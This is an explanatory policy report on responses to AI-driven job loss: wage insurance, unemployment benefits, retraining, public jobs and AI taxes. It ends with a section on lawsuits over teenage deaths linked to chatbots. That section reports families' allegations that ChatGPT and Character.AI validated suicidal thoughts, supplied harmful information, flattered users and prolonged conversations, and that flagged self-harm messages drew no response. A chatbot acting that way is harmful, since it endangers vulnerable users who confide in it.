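Random assignment usually gives stronger evidence than comparing workers on either side of an age limit, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about disability insurance or anything else that changes at 50. Hyman and colleagues point to the trial's small sample, but with about 4,000 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference of 4.4 points, so the effect was probably real but modest.

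The deadline is the most likely reason for the weaker result. Six in ten people offered the supplement did not find a job in time, and only two in ten received a payment. In the American scheme, more than 30 percent of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. TAA's pilot had the same deadline before 2009, and few people received payments then either. The Canadian trial also covered only jobs of at least 30 hours a week.

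The higher replacement rate may explain why earnings fell. At 75 percent, a job that pays $4,000 more is worth only $1,000 more to the worker while the payments last. People in focus groups said the offer led them to consider entry-level jobs but did not make them search harder or start sooner.

The comparison groups also had different benefits to fall back on. American workers just under 50 spent almost a year and a half out of work on average, so there was plenty of room to shorten that time. Hyman and colleagues used a model of job search to test whether the long TAA benefits had inflated their result, and found that ordinary benefits would shrink the effect by at most 7 percent. But in the model, wage insurance shortens the time out of work by only about half a quarter, compared with a full quarter in the data. The difference is within the margin of error, but it is still a reason to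 expect somewhat less from a new scheme.

A German program for workers aged 50 and over covered half of the wage loss in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but workers had to apply before starting their new job. So few applied that researchers could not estimate the program's effect with any precision.

The success of wage insurance can therefore depend on administrative details. A new scheme should not have a short deadline, and unemployment offices should tell people about it as soon as they file a claim, so that the offer can affect how they search for work. Voyer points out that with an early offer, the government also pays many people who would have taken the same job anyway. Given the Canadian result, Congress should budget for a net cost and not count on savings.

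Voyer also distinguishes two possible aims of a wage supplement. One is to get people back to work faster, and the trial was disappointing in that respect. The other is to compensate people who bear an unusually large share of the losses from economic change, which a supplement can do even if nobody finds a job sooner. Recipients in Canada got an average of 8,705 Canadian dollars, a real help after a pay cut.

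### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants a federal wage insurance scheme for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Its *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026) gives the example of a 56-year-old who loses a job to automation and finds another at much lower pay. Workers "over a certain age" would temporarily receive part of the difference between their old and new pay. *Resilient by Design* (2025), by the economist Ioana Marinescu, would combine wage insurance with retraining and longer unemployment benefits for workers displaced by AI. According to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*, the policy framework of the AI company Anthropic also calls for wage insurance if AI causes a relatively mild rise in unemployment.

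Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has worked on wage insurance proposals since the 1980s. In 2015 he argued that payments should depend on the size of the loss and add to what unemployment insurance does in a downturn, according to a Brookings summary. He has since published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which applies his thinking to AI and includes cost estimates.

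Third Way's memo does not specify a minimum age, replacement rate, cap or cost for wage insurance, but it proposes ways to pay for its whole plan, which also includes training and a national unemployment system. Taxing investment income more like wages would raise roughly $40 billion a year, by its estimate. Ending a rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited could raise more than $200 billion over ten years.

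The cost depends on the missing details. If a million people a year qualified and received the TAA average of $5,600 each, payments to one year's group would total $5.6 billion. But if the typical worker went from earning $120,000 to $80,000, and the scheme covered half of the loss for two years without a cap, each would receive $40,000 and the total would be $40 billion. That would use up a full year of revenue from Third Way's new tax on investment income, leaving none for unemployment benefits or training.

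Bills in Congress have focused on training and on measuring AI's effects. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, for example, would set up a national board to support training and education for workers affected by AI. GovAI reviewed earlier bills, called them first steps, and said a fuller response would need, among other things, stronger support such as unemployment insurance. Bringing back Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in its old form would restore wage insurance, but only for people who lost their jobs to trade.

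States could try the idea first. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo suggested state pilots that top up the pay of workers who take lower-paid jobs. She thinks governors would want philanthropists to carry much of the financial risk. Pilots that chose participants at random would be especially useful, because the US evidence comes from workers around age 50 and the Canadian trial is three decades old.

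Some critics expect little from any such program. In a commentary published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, Solon and Gramm argue that past efforts to ease people into new jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else. The Canadian trial partly supports this, but the American results contradict it, at least for a small program for older workers.

### New graduates have no former wage to insure

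Wage insurance would not help young people who can't get a first job in their field, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest so far. Payroll records and studies of firms that adopted AI suggest that employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than laid off staff. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer and works in a store instead may lose as much income as an experienced programmer who takes a pay cut. But the graduate would get no payment, because wage insurance is calculated from the wage in the job a worker lost.

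One way around this would be to use a fixed benchmark instead of the old wage. Another Canadian experiment, the Self-Sufficiency Project, paid half the difference between a person's earnings and such a benchmark. Hyman and colleagues report that its effects were close to those of the American scheme and that it also paid for itself. Under the same formula, with a benchmark of $50,000 for new graduates, someone who took a job at $34,000 would receive $8,000 a year.

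Deciding who qualifies would be difficult. Many graduates earned less than $50,000 in their first job long before ChatGPT, and nobody can identify the ones who would have earned more without AI. The program would therefore become a general wage subsidy for low-paid young people. There may be good arguments for such a subsidy, but it would be much larger than wage insurance and wouldn't insure against a particular loss.

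A minimum age of 50 would narrow the coverage further. In the payroll records, employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has held up well, but that could change if AI agents take over whole jobs. The telephone operators whom AT&T replaced in the 1920s and 1930s are a precedent, because those who found other work were more likely to end up in a lower-paying occupation. Wage insurance suits people in that position, including many well under 50.

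The old limit on earnings is also poorly suited to job losses from AI, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are well paid. A programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing from the TAA scheme. If Congress removed the earnings limit but kept the $10,000 cap, the programmer's payments would run out after six months. Higher limits would fix this, but more of the money would go to people who still earn more than most Americans.

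### Whether workers should have to prove that AI was the cause

Third Way's and Marinescu's plans are both for workers displaced by AI, so someone would have to decide whose job losses AI caused. TAA shows how hard that is, even for a cause as visible as imports. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Labor Department. An investigator then looked for sales lost to imports, a move of production abroad, or a close business link to a firm affected by either, and could subpoena a firm's confidential records. Even so, investigators needed considerable discretion to separate job losses caused by trade from those caused by automation.

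Investigators approved about 61 percent of petitions over the life of the program. Many rejected petitions resembled approved ones, and the outcome depended partly on which investigator got the case, so similar workers could receive very different help.

It would be harder to establish that AI caused a job loss than that imports did. Customs records show what a country imported, but no comparable record exists of the jobs lost to AI. A single Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) decision also covered everyone who lost a job at a plant, whereas AI may eliminate a few jobs in each department, such as one in accounting and two in marketing.

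A slow decision on eligibility would also defeat the purpose, because wage insurance speeds up the return to work only if people know while they are searching that they will get the money. Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, names speed as one lesson from trade assistance that applies to AI-related job loss.

Requiring proof that AI caused a job loss limits the cost and may make it easier to tax AI companies to pay for the scheme. But an accountant who loses $16,000 a year because a client went bankrupt needs help as much as one who loses it because of software. Congress could instead control the cost with rules that are easier to check. The Canadian trial required a permanent job loss after at least three years of continuous employment, and Voyer suggests that a scheme could also be limited to mass layoffs. The employment requirement suits AI better because it would include people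 who lose their jobs one at a time.

### When pay falls across a whole occupation

Wage insurance works best when a worker loses a job but other employers still pay well for similar skills. Two years of payments then give the worker time to get back to the old wage. If AI lowers pay for translators everywhere, for example, a translator who loses a job may never earn the old wage again, and the payments would only delay the full loss.

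Translators who keep their jobs at lower pay would get nothing, because they have not lost a job. Those who are laid off after a gradual decline in pay would also get less. For example, a worker's salary might fall from $60,000 to $50,000 before a layoff, and the worker might then find a job at $44,000. If the scheme counts only the last salary, the insured loss is $6,000 and the payment is half of that, or $3,000 a year. It would have been $8,000 if the layoff had come before the pay cut. Congress could base the payment on the worker's best-paid recent years instead, which would cost more but cover more of the decline.

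The subsidy could also push pay down further. If thousands of displaced translators can afford to accept less, employers have less need to raise their offers, and workers without the subsidy have to compete at the lower wage. The American scheme was too small to show whether this would happen.

A severe shortage of jobs would be an even bigger problem, because wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find work. Voyer warns that a supplement is unlikely to work where few jobs are available. Hyman and colleagues found no significant difference in the scheme's effects between counties with high and low unemployment, which suggests that it can work in an ordinary weak local job market. But about one in five workers just too young for the scheme found no job within four years, and wage insurance would not have changed that. Marinescu's proposal therefore uses wage insurance only while job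 losses are temporary, and switches to a guaranteed income if AI permanently leaves many people without work.

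## Unemployment benefits, retraining, public jobs and taxes on AI

In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu distinguishes temporary unemployment from lasting job scarcity, which is also a good way to judge the other remedies. Retraining does little good if there are no jobs to train for, and a permanent payment to everyone is an expensive way to get through a recession.

### Who gets unemployment insurance

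Employers fund most of unemployment insurance through payroll taxes, and each state sets its own benefits within federal rules. To qualify, people must generally have lost a job through no fault of their own, have earned enough over about a year, and be looking for work. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks. The limit is 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina, and 30 in Massachusetts, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, a brief from the Washington research group Equitable Growth.

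These rules leave out many of the people AI may affect first. New graduates have no earnings record, and gig workers and other self-employed people have no employer paying unemployment tax for them. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* puts the number of self-employed workers at 16.5 million in 2025. Many people who qualify never apply, because they find the rules confusing or the process too complicated.

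Congress temporarily opened unemployment benefits to self-employed people during the pandemic, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88 percent. It fell back to about 25 percent after the programs expired in September 2021, according to the budget think tank CBPP. State rules still affected who received benefits during the expansion. Equitable Growth reports a share of 90 percent in California and 25 percent in Florida.

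The pandemic also showed how little time Congress may have. New unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, and by then it was too late for a thorough reform, according to *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026) by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for larger benefits. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) says that many states ran their unemployment systems on old software, took months to put emergency extensions in place and made billions of dollars in improper payments.

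### What Wyden's bill would change

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, released a draft bill on October 23, 2026. Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren co-sponsor it, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Its best-known provision would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reaches 8.5 percent, as Blake (2026) reported in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*.

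Other provisions would apply at any level of unemployment. Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits by January 2028. The weekly benefit would be at least 75 percent of a worker's average weekly pay in their highest-paid recent quarter, up to a state maximum. That maximum would have to be at least two thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

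For a worker who earned $60,000 a year, or $15,000 in the best quarter, 75 percent of that quarter's wages spread over 13 weeks is $865 a week. If the average wage in the state is $1,200 a week and the state sets the lowest maximum allowed, the worker's benefit is capped at $800, or about 69 percent of the old wage. A programmer who earned $120,000 would also get $800, or about 35 percent. The bill would therefore replace a much larger share of wages for a displaced receptionist than for many of the well-paid people whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

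The draft also includes an allowance for jobseekers whom ordinary unemployment insurance doesn't cover. Wyden's draft builds on a 2025 bill whose allowance was open to self-employed people and new entrants to the labor force, among others (Senator Bennet's office, 2025). That allowance was $250 a week, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. Such an allowance would reach young people whom wage insurance misses while they are out of work, but not if they settle for a lower-paid job.

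The part of the bill aimed most directly at AI is Transition Wages, a program for displaced workers who retrain. Blake reported that it could provide up to 26 additional weeks of support, and that the bill would also create income support lasting up to two years. Someone would again have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to technology. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends strengthening unemployment insurance for everyone and warns that a separate program for AI would face disputes over eligibility and depend on Congress to renew it. TAA ended in 2022 because Congress did not renew it.

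Longer benefits are expensive when many people need them. If five million people each drew $500 a week for an extra 26 weeks, it would cost $65 billion. Wyden's draft will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. He can reintroduce it in a Senate that Democrats control, but President Trump could still veto it.

### How longer benefits affect job search

The usual objection to longer benefits is that people search less hard for work, and there is some evidence for this. *Potential Unemployment Insurance Duration and Labor Supply* (Johnston and Mas, 2018) compares people who filed claims just before and just after Missouri suddenly cut benefits by 16 weeks in 2011. For each week of benefits people lost, they spent about a quarter of a week less out of work. If an increase has the opposite effect, 26 more weeks of benefits would keep a typical recipient out of work for six or seven weeks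 longer.

Other research on downturns has found smaller effects. Anthropic's framework cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic which found that longer benefits barely reduced job search and let households keep paying for essentials. This may be because when openings are scarce, a job that one person is slow to take goes to someone else, so total employment barely changes.

More time to search can also lead to a better job. After North Carolina cut the amount and duration of its unemployment benefits in 2013, workers ended up in less suitable jobs at lower pay, according to Equitable Growth. Search time matters more if AI displaces people with similar skills at once, because they would compete for the same openings.

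The evidence supports longer benefits during a recession, ideally through an automatic rule. Since 1970, the federal Extended Benefits program has offered 13 to 20 extra weeks in states with high unemployment, but its triggers work so poorly that Congress has had to pass temporary expansions nine times. Benefits don't teach anyone a new occupation, though. If AI permanently lowers demand for translators, another 26 weeks of benefits would give a translator more time to look for work but wouldn't improve their prospects in translation.

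### What retraining has achieved

How well retraining works depends heavily on the kind of program. In the late 1980s, researchers took about 20,000 applicants to the main federal training program and randomly chose who got access and who had to wait. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom and colleagues, 1997) reports that access raised earnings over 30 months by about 10 percent for adult women and 5 percent for adult men, but did not raise earnings for people under 22. That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes general training will help young people who can't get a first job.

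The research firm Mathematica later ran a randomized trial of a successor program. Career counseling and help with job searches raised earnings, but adding federal money for training did not raise them further within 30 months. Many people without that money found training elsewhere, so the trial was a better test of the funding than of training itself.

Two studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached opposite conclusions about its effect on earnings. A 2012 Mathematica study found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year than similar unemployed people who did not participate. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) used the fact that some government investigators approved more petitions than others. Workers whose petitions were approved because they happened to get a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers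 whose petitions were denied by stricter ones. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year.

Hyman's comparison is more convincing, because the chance assignment of an investigator is less likely to be related to a worker's prospects than the decision to join a program. But his estimate covers everything TAA offered, including long unemployment benefits, so training may not account for all of the gains. The gains could also fade sooner than they did for the workers he studied if AI makes new skills obsolete faster.

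Training programs built around the employers in one industry have done best. They find out which jobs local employers struggle to fill, screen applicants, train them for those jobs and help them get hired. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials and found earnings gains of 12 to 34 percent after training. Participants earned more mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations, not just because they were more likely to work.

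A national version of these programs would probably do less for people displaced by AI than the trials did for their participants. The trials enrolled low-wage workers who had passed a screening, so the results may not apply to, for example, accountants in their fifties. A program that trains 200 people for 200 local vacancies can succeed, but training 20,000 for the same market would produce far more applicants than jobs. Per Scholas, one of the most successful providers, prepared people for entry-level jobs in information technology, where AI may now be reducing hiring. GovAI also questions whether the training pilots, grants and tax credits in the bills before Congress can grow fast enough if AI's effects arrive quickly.

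Some of these bills would also fail to help the people who most need it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a tax credit for companies that train their employees in AI. The credit would equal 30 percent of the training cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. This could help people keep their jobs, but it would not help people who have lost a job or never been hired.

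Senator Mark Kelly's bill would reach more people. In his office's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), supporters say it would tax the AI industry to pay for job training, a stronger safety net and paid work that leads to a credential.

### Public jobs and direct payments

The government could also pay for jobs directly. Rep. Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act would create a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, nonprofits, unions and others. They would hire people to build housing, modernize infrastructure and care for children and the elderly, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Casar's model is the Works Progress Administration of the 1930s, which employed millions of people.

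Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a resolution calling for a federal job guarantee, under which the government would provide a job to anyone who wants one. Her 2021 version called for pay of at least $15 an hour. The resolution states a goal but would not itself create or fund any jobs.

Public jobs have a poor record of helping people return to regular work. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined more than 200 studies of employment programs from around the world and found that public jobs did little to raise participants' later employment, while training tended to raise it after two or three years. This is a serious objection to public jobs if AI's effects are temporary. If regular jobs stay scarce, however, participants may have few to return to, and the main benefits become the wage and the work itself.

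The practical objections to a job guarantee are its cost and the mismatch between the jobs and some workers' skills. A full-time job at $15 an hour pays $31,200 a year, so a million such jobs would cost about $31 billion in wages alone, before supervision and materials. A guarantee would also attract people who already have lower-paid private jobs. Some displaced office workers could run a child care center or keep its accounts, but many couldn't immediately work in construction or nursing care.

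Direct payments avoid the problem of finding suitable work. The New York politician Alex Bores has proposed an "AI dividend" that would begin once certain triggers are met. Marinescu's version, the Digital Dividend, would start as a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. It could grow if jobs became permanently scarce. Starting small would let the government set up the payment system before many people depended on it.

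Even a small universal payment costs a lot and replaces little of a lost wage. Paying $100 a month to about 270 million adults would cost roughly $320 billion a year. A worker whose pay had fallen by $16,000 would get $1,200 a year, the same as someone whose pay had risen.

Sanders would fund payments to Americans through public ownership of AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on AI companies above a certain size, paid in shares worth 50 percent of each company, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*. The public would gain if AI companies became very profitable, even if wages fell. One objection is that investors who have seen the government take half of one successful industry will be warier of funding the next.

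### How a tax on AI would work

Casar would pay for his jobs program with an excise tax, which is a tax on particular goods or services. His bill, officially titled *To impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage*, went to two House committees in August 2026. The formula is:

tax = the larger of (token rate × market value of tokens) and (revenue rate × AI revenue)

The rates start at 2 percent of the market value of a company's tokens and 3 percent of its AI revenue, and the company owes whichever amount is larger. For a company with $10 billion in AI revenue and tokens worth $12 billion, the token amount is $240 million and the revenue amount is $300 million, so it owes $300 million. At these rates, the token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. That could happen if a company processes many tokens that nobody pays for, such as those in a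 free chatbot. According to TaxProf Blog, Casar told DealBook that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

In March 2026, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, was planning a tax on AI companies' revenue, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Companies would not be able to deduct the tax from their taxable income. The plan also included federal support for state and local governments that hire people whose jobs AI has eliminated.

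Casar stresses that a tax on revenue raises money even if AI replaces workers before AI companies make a profit. But the tax can be heavy for companies with thin margins. If a company earns a profit of $5 on every $100 of sales, a 3 percent tax takes $3 of the $5, unless the company can raise its prices.

The starting rates would also raise little money relative to the number of people who need work. If taxable sales came to $100 billion, the tax would bring in about $3 billion, enough for 60,000 jobs at a total cost of $50,000 each. At the current unemployment rate of 4 percent, nearly seven million people are looking for work. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, sees the low initial revenue as a strength because the tax would stay small unless AI replaced many workers, in which case it would raise money to help them.

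### Who would pay, and whether AI use would slow

Casar wants AI providers, not consumers, to bear the tax. Congress can decide which company sends the money to the Treasury, but it can't fully control who ends up paying. Providers can add the tax to their prices if customers have no good alternative, but they will have to absorb more of it if customers can easily switch to an untaxed model.

A company can instead download an *open-weight* model and run it itself. Casar's bill would tax companies that use such models to reduce workforce costs. That would close a loophole, but the government would have to find out why a company is using AI. A company whose staff shrank could say that it installed the model to serve more customers.

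Supporters also want the tax to correct an imbalance. OnLabor, a blog on labor law, summarizes an argument by Bill Gates and others that the tax system favors machines because employers pay payroll tax on people but not on AI. Employers can deduct both wages and AI costs, so the payroll tax is the more important difference. The employer's share is 7.65 percent of most wages. An AI tax of 3 percent would offset less than half of that, even if providers passed the whole tax on to employers.

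A tax this low would rarely change a decision to automate. If AI can do the work of a $50,000 employee for $20,000, the tax adds at most $600 to the AI's cost. The tax matters only where AI is barely cheaper than the worker. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation in those cases does workers the most harm for the least gain. That is a good argument for a small tax.

But the tax would also discourage some uses of AI that help workers, since a nurse's AI assistant uses tokens too. A higher rate would protect more jobs but prevent more useful adoption. Osmonbekov reported that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10 percent token tax. That doesn't show how such a rate would affect a small firm that has only just begun to benefit from AI.

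Wyden would instead impose an excise tax on data center operators, with some of the money going to displaced workers, and remove several tax breaks. In a white paper, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) argues that the package would fall mainly on the largest technology companies and would not stop construction. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, objects that denying data centers a tax break that other businesses get would complicate the tax code, make arbitrary distinctions and perhaps push investment abroad. Companies would find it harder to avoid a tax on AI sales by building data centers abroad, provided the tax also covered foreign companies selling to Americans.

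### Tying help to the unemployment rate

Several proposed programs would expand automatically as unemployment rises. This would avoid the delay of passing an emergency law, and nobody would have to prove that AI caused a particular layoff.

| Proposal | Unemployment rate | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | Above 5% | Tax rates on AI rise, funding more public jobs |
| Schatz's second planned bill | Above 5.5% for two quarters in a row | An automatic response across the government |
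| Wyden's draft | 8.5% | Unemployment benefits last up to 52 weeks |
| Anthropic's second tier | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, support for hard-hit industries, payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Anthropic's third tier | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support and possibly new taxes |

Casar's bill uses a slightly broader unemployment rate that also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. With official unemployment at 4.0 percent in November 2026, none of the other triggers in the table is close to being met.

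AI could also do considerable harm without setting off these triggers. In the worst scenario that Dynan and colleagues considered, unemployment rises by only 2 percentage points, because many displaced workers leave the labor force. That would take today's rate to about 6 percent, enough for Schatz's trigger but not for Wyden's 52 weeks. The losses among young workers in the payroll data would have raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.6 points. A better trigger would also include the share of people in work, perhaps separately for young adults.

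The tax could also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. A financial crisis, for example, would raise unemployment and therefore the tax. Such an increase is acceptable for unemployment benefits, which people need however they lost their jobs, but it is harder to justify for a tax meant to reflect the damage AI does.

Anthropic's framework begins with measures for unemployment of about 5 percent, including wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles, and investment accounts that would give every American a financial stake in economic growth. The company suggests that AI firms' shares could help fund the accounts. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, Anthropic would also support rules to slow the pace at which employers displace workers.

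Anthropic has a commercial interest in these choices. It lists taxes on tokens, computing power or revenue only as candidates for its third tier, and says it isn't ready to advocate any specific policy there. Under that plan, the company would pay no special AI tax until unemployment had passed historical peaks, whereas Casar's tax would apply at today's unemployment rate. But some of Anthropic's other ideas could cost it money. Rules that slow displacement would reduce its sales, although it insists that they apply to every firm, which would also keep competitors from taking its customers.

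Congress could also study the problem before choosing a remedy. The Economy of the Future Commission Act of 2026 is among the six bills GovAI reviewed. A commission could help settle which triggers to use, but its advice would matter only if Congress acted on it in time. NELP points out that when the pandemic began, Congress had still not made the sweeping reforms of unemployment insurance that earlier bipartisan commissions had recommended.

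### The case against a larger safety net

The conservative case starts from the benefits of letting old jobs disappear. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former Republican senator from Texas, argue that new technology makes society richer by freeing workers and capital to produce more valuable things. The more smoothly workers and capital move, the larger the gain. They credit Americans' high living standards partly to an unusual ability to make such moves. They conclude that programs that delay these moves hurt society as a whole and could leave millions of people idle.

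Some of the evidence supports them. Longer benefits kept people in Missouri out of work for longer, general training did not help young people in the 1980s trial, and Mathematica found lower earnings among TAA participants after four years. A large program that Congress put together in a hurry could easily repeat the weaker results.

But workers often struggle to move into new jobs without government help, as AT&T's telephone operators and workers displaced by Chinese imports did. Some programs have also sped up the process that Solon and Gramm want to protect. Wage insurance got older workers back into jobs sooner, and training built around employers' needs moved people into better-paid occupations. Even unemployment benefits can help an economy make better use of people's skills, for example when they spare an engineer from having to take the first job offered.

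Their argument also depends on more valuable work being available for people to move to. If AI does that work too, those jobs won't exist, and cutting benefits can't move people into them sooner. Marinescu reads the research as showing that generous support generally discourages work only to a limited extent, and she similarly argues that this concern matters less if jobs are scarce throughout the economy.

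## Deaths, lawsuits and investigations involving chatbots and minors

The debate about chatbots and children began with a few deaths and the lawsuits that followed. The lawsuits are unusually detailed because AI companies store users' conversations with chatbots. They are also one-sided, because the public has seen those conversations mostly through the families' complaints. By December 2026, no court had decided whether a chatbot caused the death in any of the four cases below.

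| Case | Age | Product | What the family alleges | Company's answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 14 | Character.AI | An intimate relationship with a chatbot character led to his death | The First Amendment protects the chatbot's output | Settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | 16 | ChatGPT | Replies validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him harmful information | He misused ChatGPT, which repeatedly pointed him to help | Pending in San Francisco |
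| Lacey v. OpenAI | 17 | ChatGPT | The product made him dependent and gave him harmful information | ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply | Pending in San Francisco |
| Habib v. OpenAI | 15 | ChatGPT | Philosophical conversations convinced him that life was suffering | Same as in Lacey | Pending in San Francisco |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with characters, most of which other users have created. Sewell Setzer III of Florida began using it soon after he turned 14 in April 2023, and his mother, Megan Garcia, says his mental health then declined severely. He died in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. She alleges that the company designed the app so that a character could pass for a real person and even a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI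 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds, but in May 2025 she let most of it proceed. At this stage, The Dispatch explains, a judge assumes that all the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the plaintiff could win on that basis. The ruling therefore matters legally but is not evidence about why Sewell died. The parties have since settled, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), so no jury will hear the case. Other families also sued Character Technologies, including the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado.

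### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's death widened the debate about companion apps to include general assistants. Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died on April 11, 2025, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and told him how to hide an earlier attempt, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025).

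The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) also alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 messages in Adam Raine's chats for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted an adult. If so, OpenAI had a working detector but had not connected it to an effective response. An amended complaint also alleges that the company relaxed its rules for conversations about suicide in the year before Adam died.

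In its November 2025 response, OpenAI said Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company cited more than 100 crisis prompts and risk factors that predated his use of the chatbot (Particle.news, *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*). Crisis prompts are messages that direct users to help, such as the 988 line, which anyone in the United States can call or text.

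Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can direct a teenager to a crisis line a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check what either side left out. When the parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, but it did not concede that this caused Adam's death.

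### The suits that followed

On February 3, 2026, a California judge ordered that Raine and 11 other suits against OpenAI go before a single judge, which OpenAI supported and Adam's father opposed (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). By December 1, the group had grown to 33 suits (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers expect at least 50, and the litigation could last for years (*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift, 2026).

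This growth doesn't show that harm is increasing, because publicity leads more families to look through old chat logs and law firms are seeking clients. Many of the plaintiffs are suing over harm to adults. Five of the first eight suits concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). A law that protected only minors would not have covered the three adults.

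The 17-year-old was Amaurie Lacey, whose father sued in November 2025. Lawyers for his father and the other early plaintiffs blame the same features of ChatGPT in every case. They say it remembers intimate details, imitates human empathy, flatters users, prolongs conversations and is available at any hour, so it can take the place of other people. Some of these features also make a chatbot useful for homework or practicing a language, and this is one reason courts may find it hard to call them defects.

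Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, the chatbot raised dark existential ideas unprompted, romanticized death and kept the conversation going when he wrote about suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused his death, because teenagers can hide distress from everyone around them.

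The case also raises doubts about relying on parents. OpenAI had introduced parental controls in 2025, but a parent has to set them up, and Habib's father said the family had no worries about ChatGPT.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under *strict product liability*, the maker of a defective product can owe damages for an injury even if it took reasonable care. Someone who sues over a service usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the provider did not take reasonable care. If courts accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, the families' cases would be harder to win, but they wouldn't end, because the families are also suing for negligence.

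In Garcia, Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is clearly a defect in the app, while a character's opinion about politics is an expression within it. A reply that encourages a suicidal teenager is harder to classify, because it is an expression that the app's design made possible.

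Her ruling doesn't bind the California court, where the plaintiffs are applying long-established product liability theories to a new technology, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines can argue that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) identifies as one of their main theories.

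### Is its output protected speech?

Character Technologies relied on a long line of cases in which courts refused to hold media companies liable for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes the supporting precedent as extensive. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots write.

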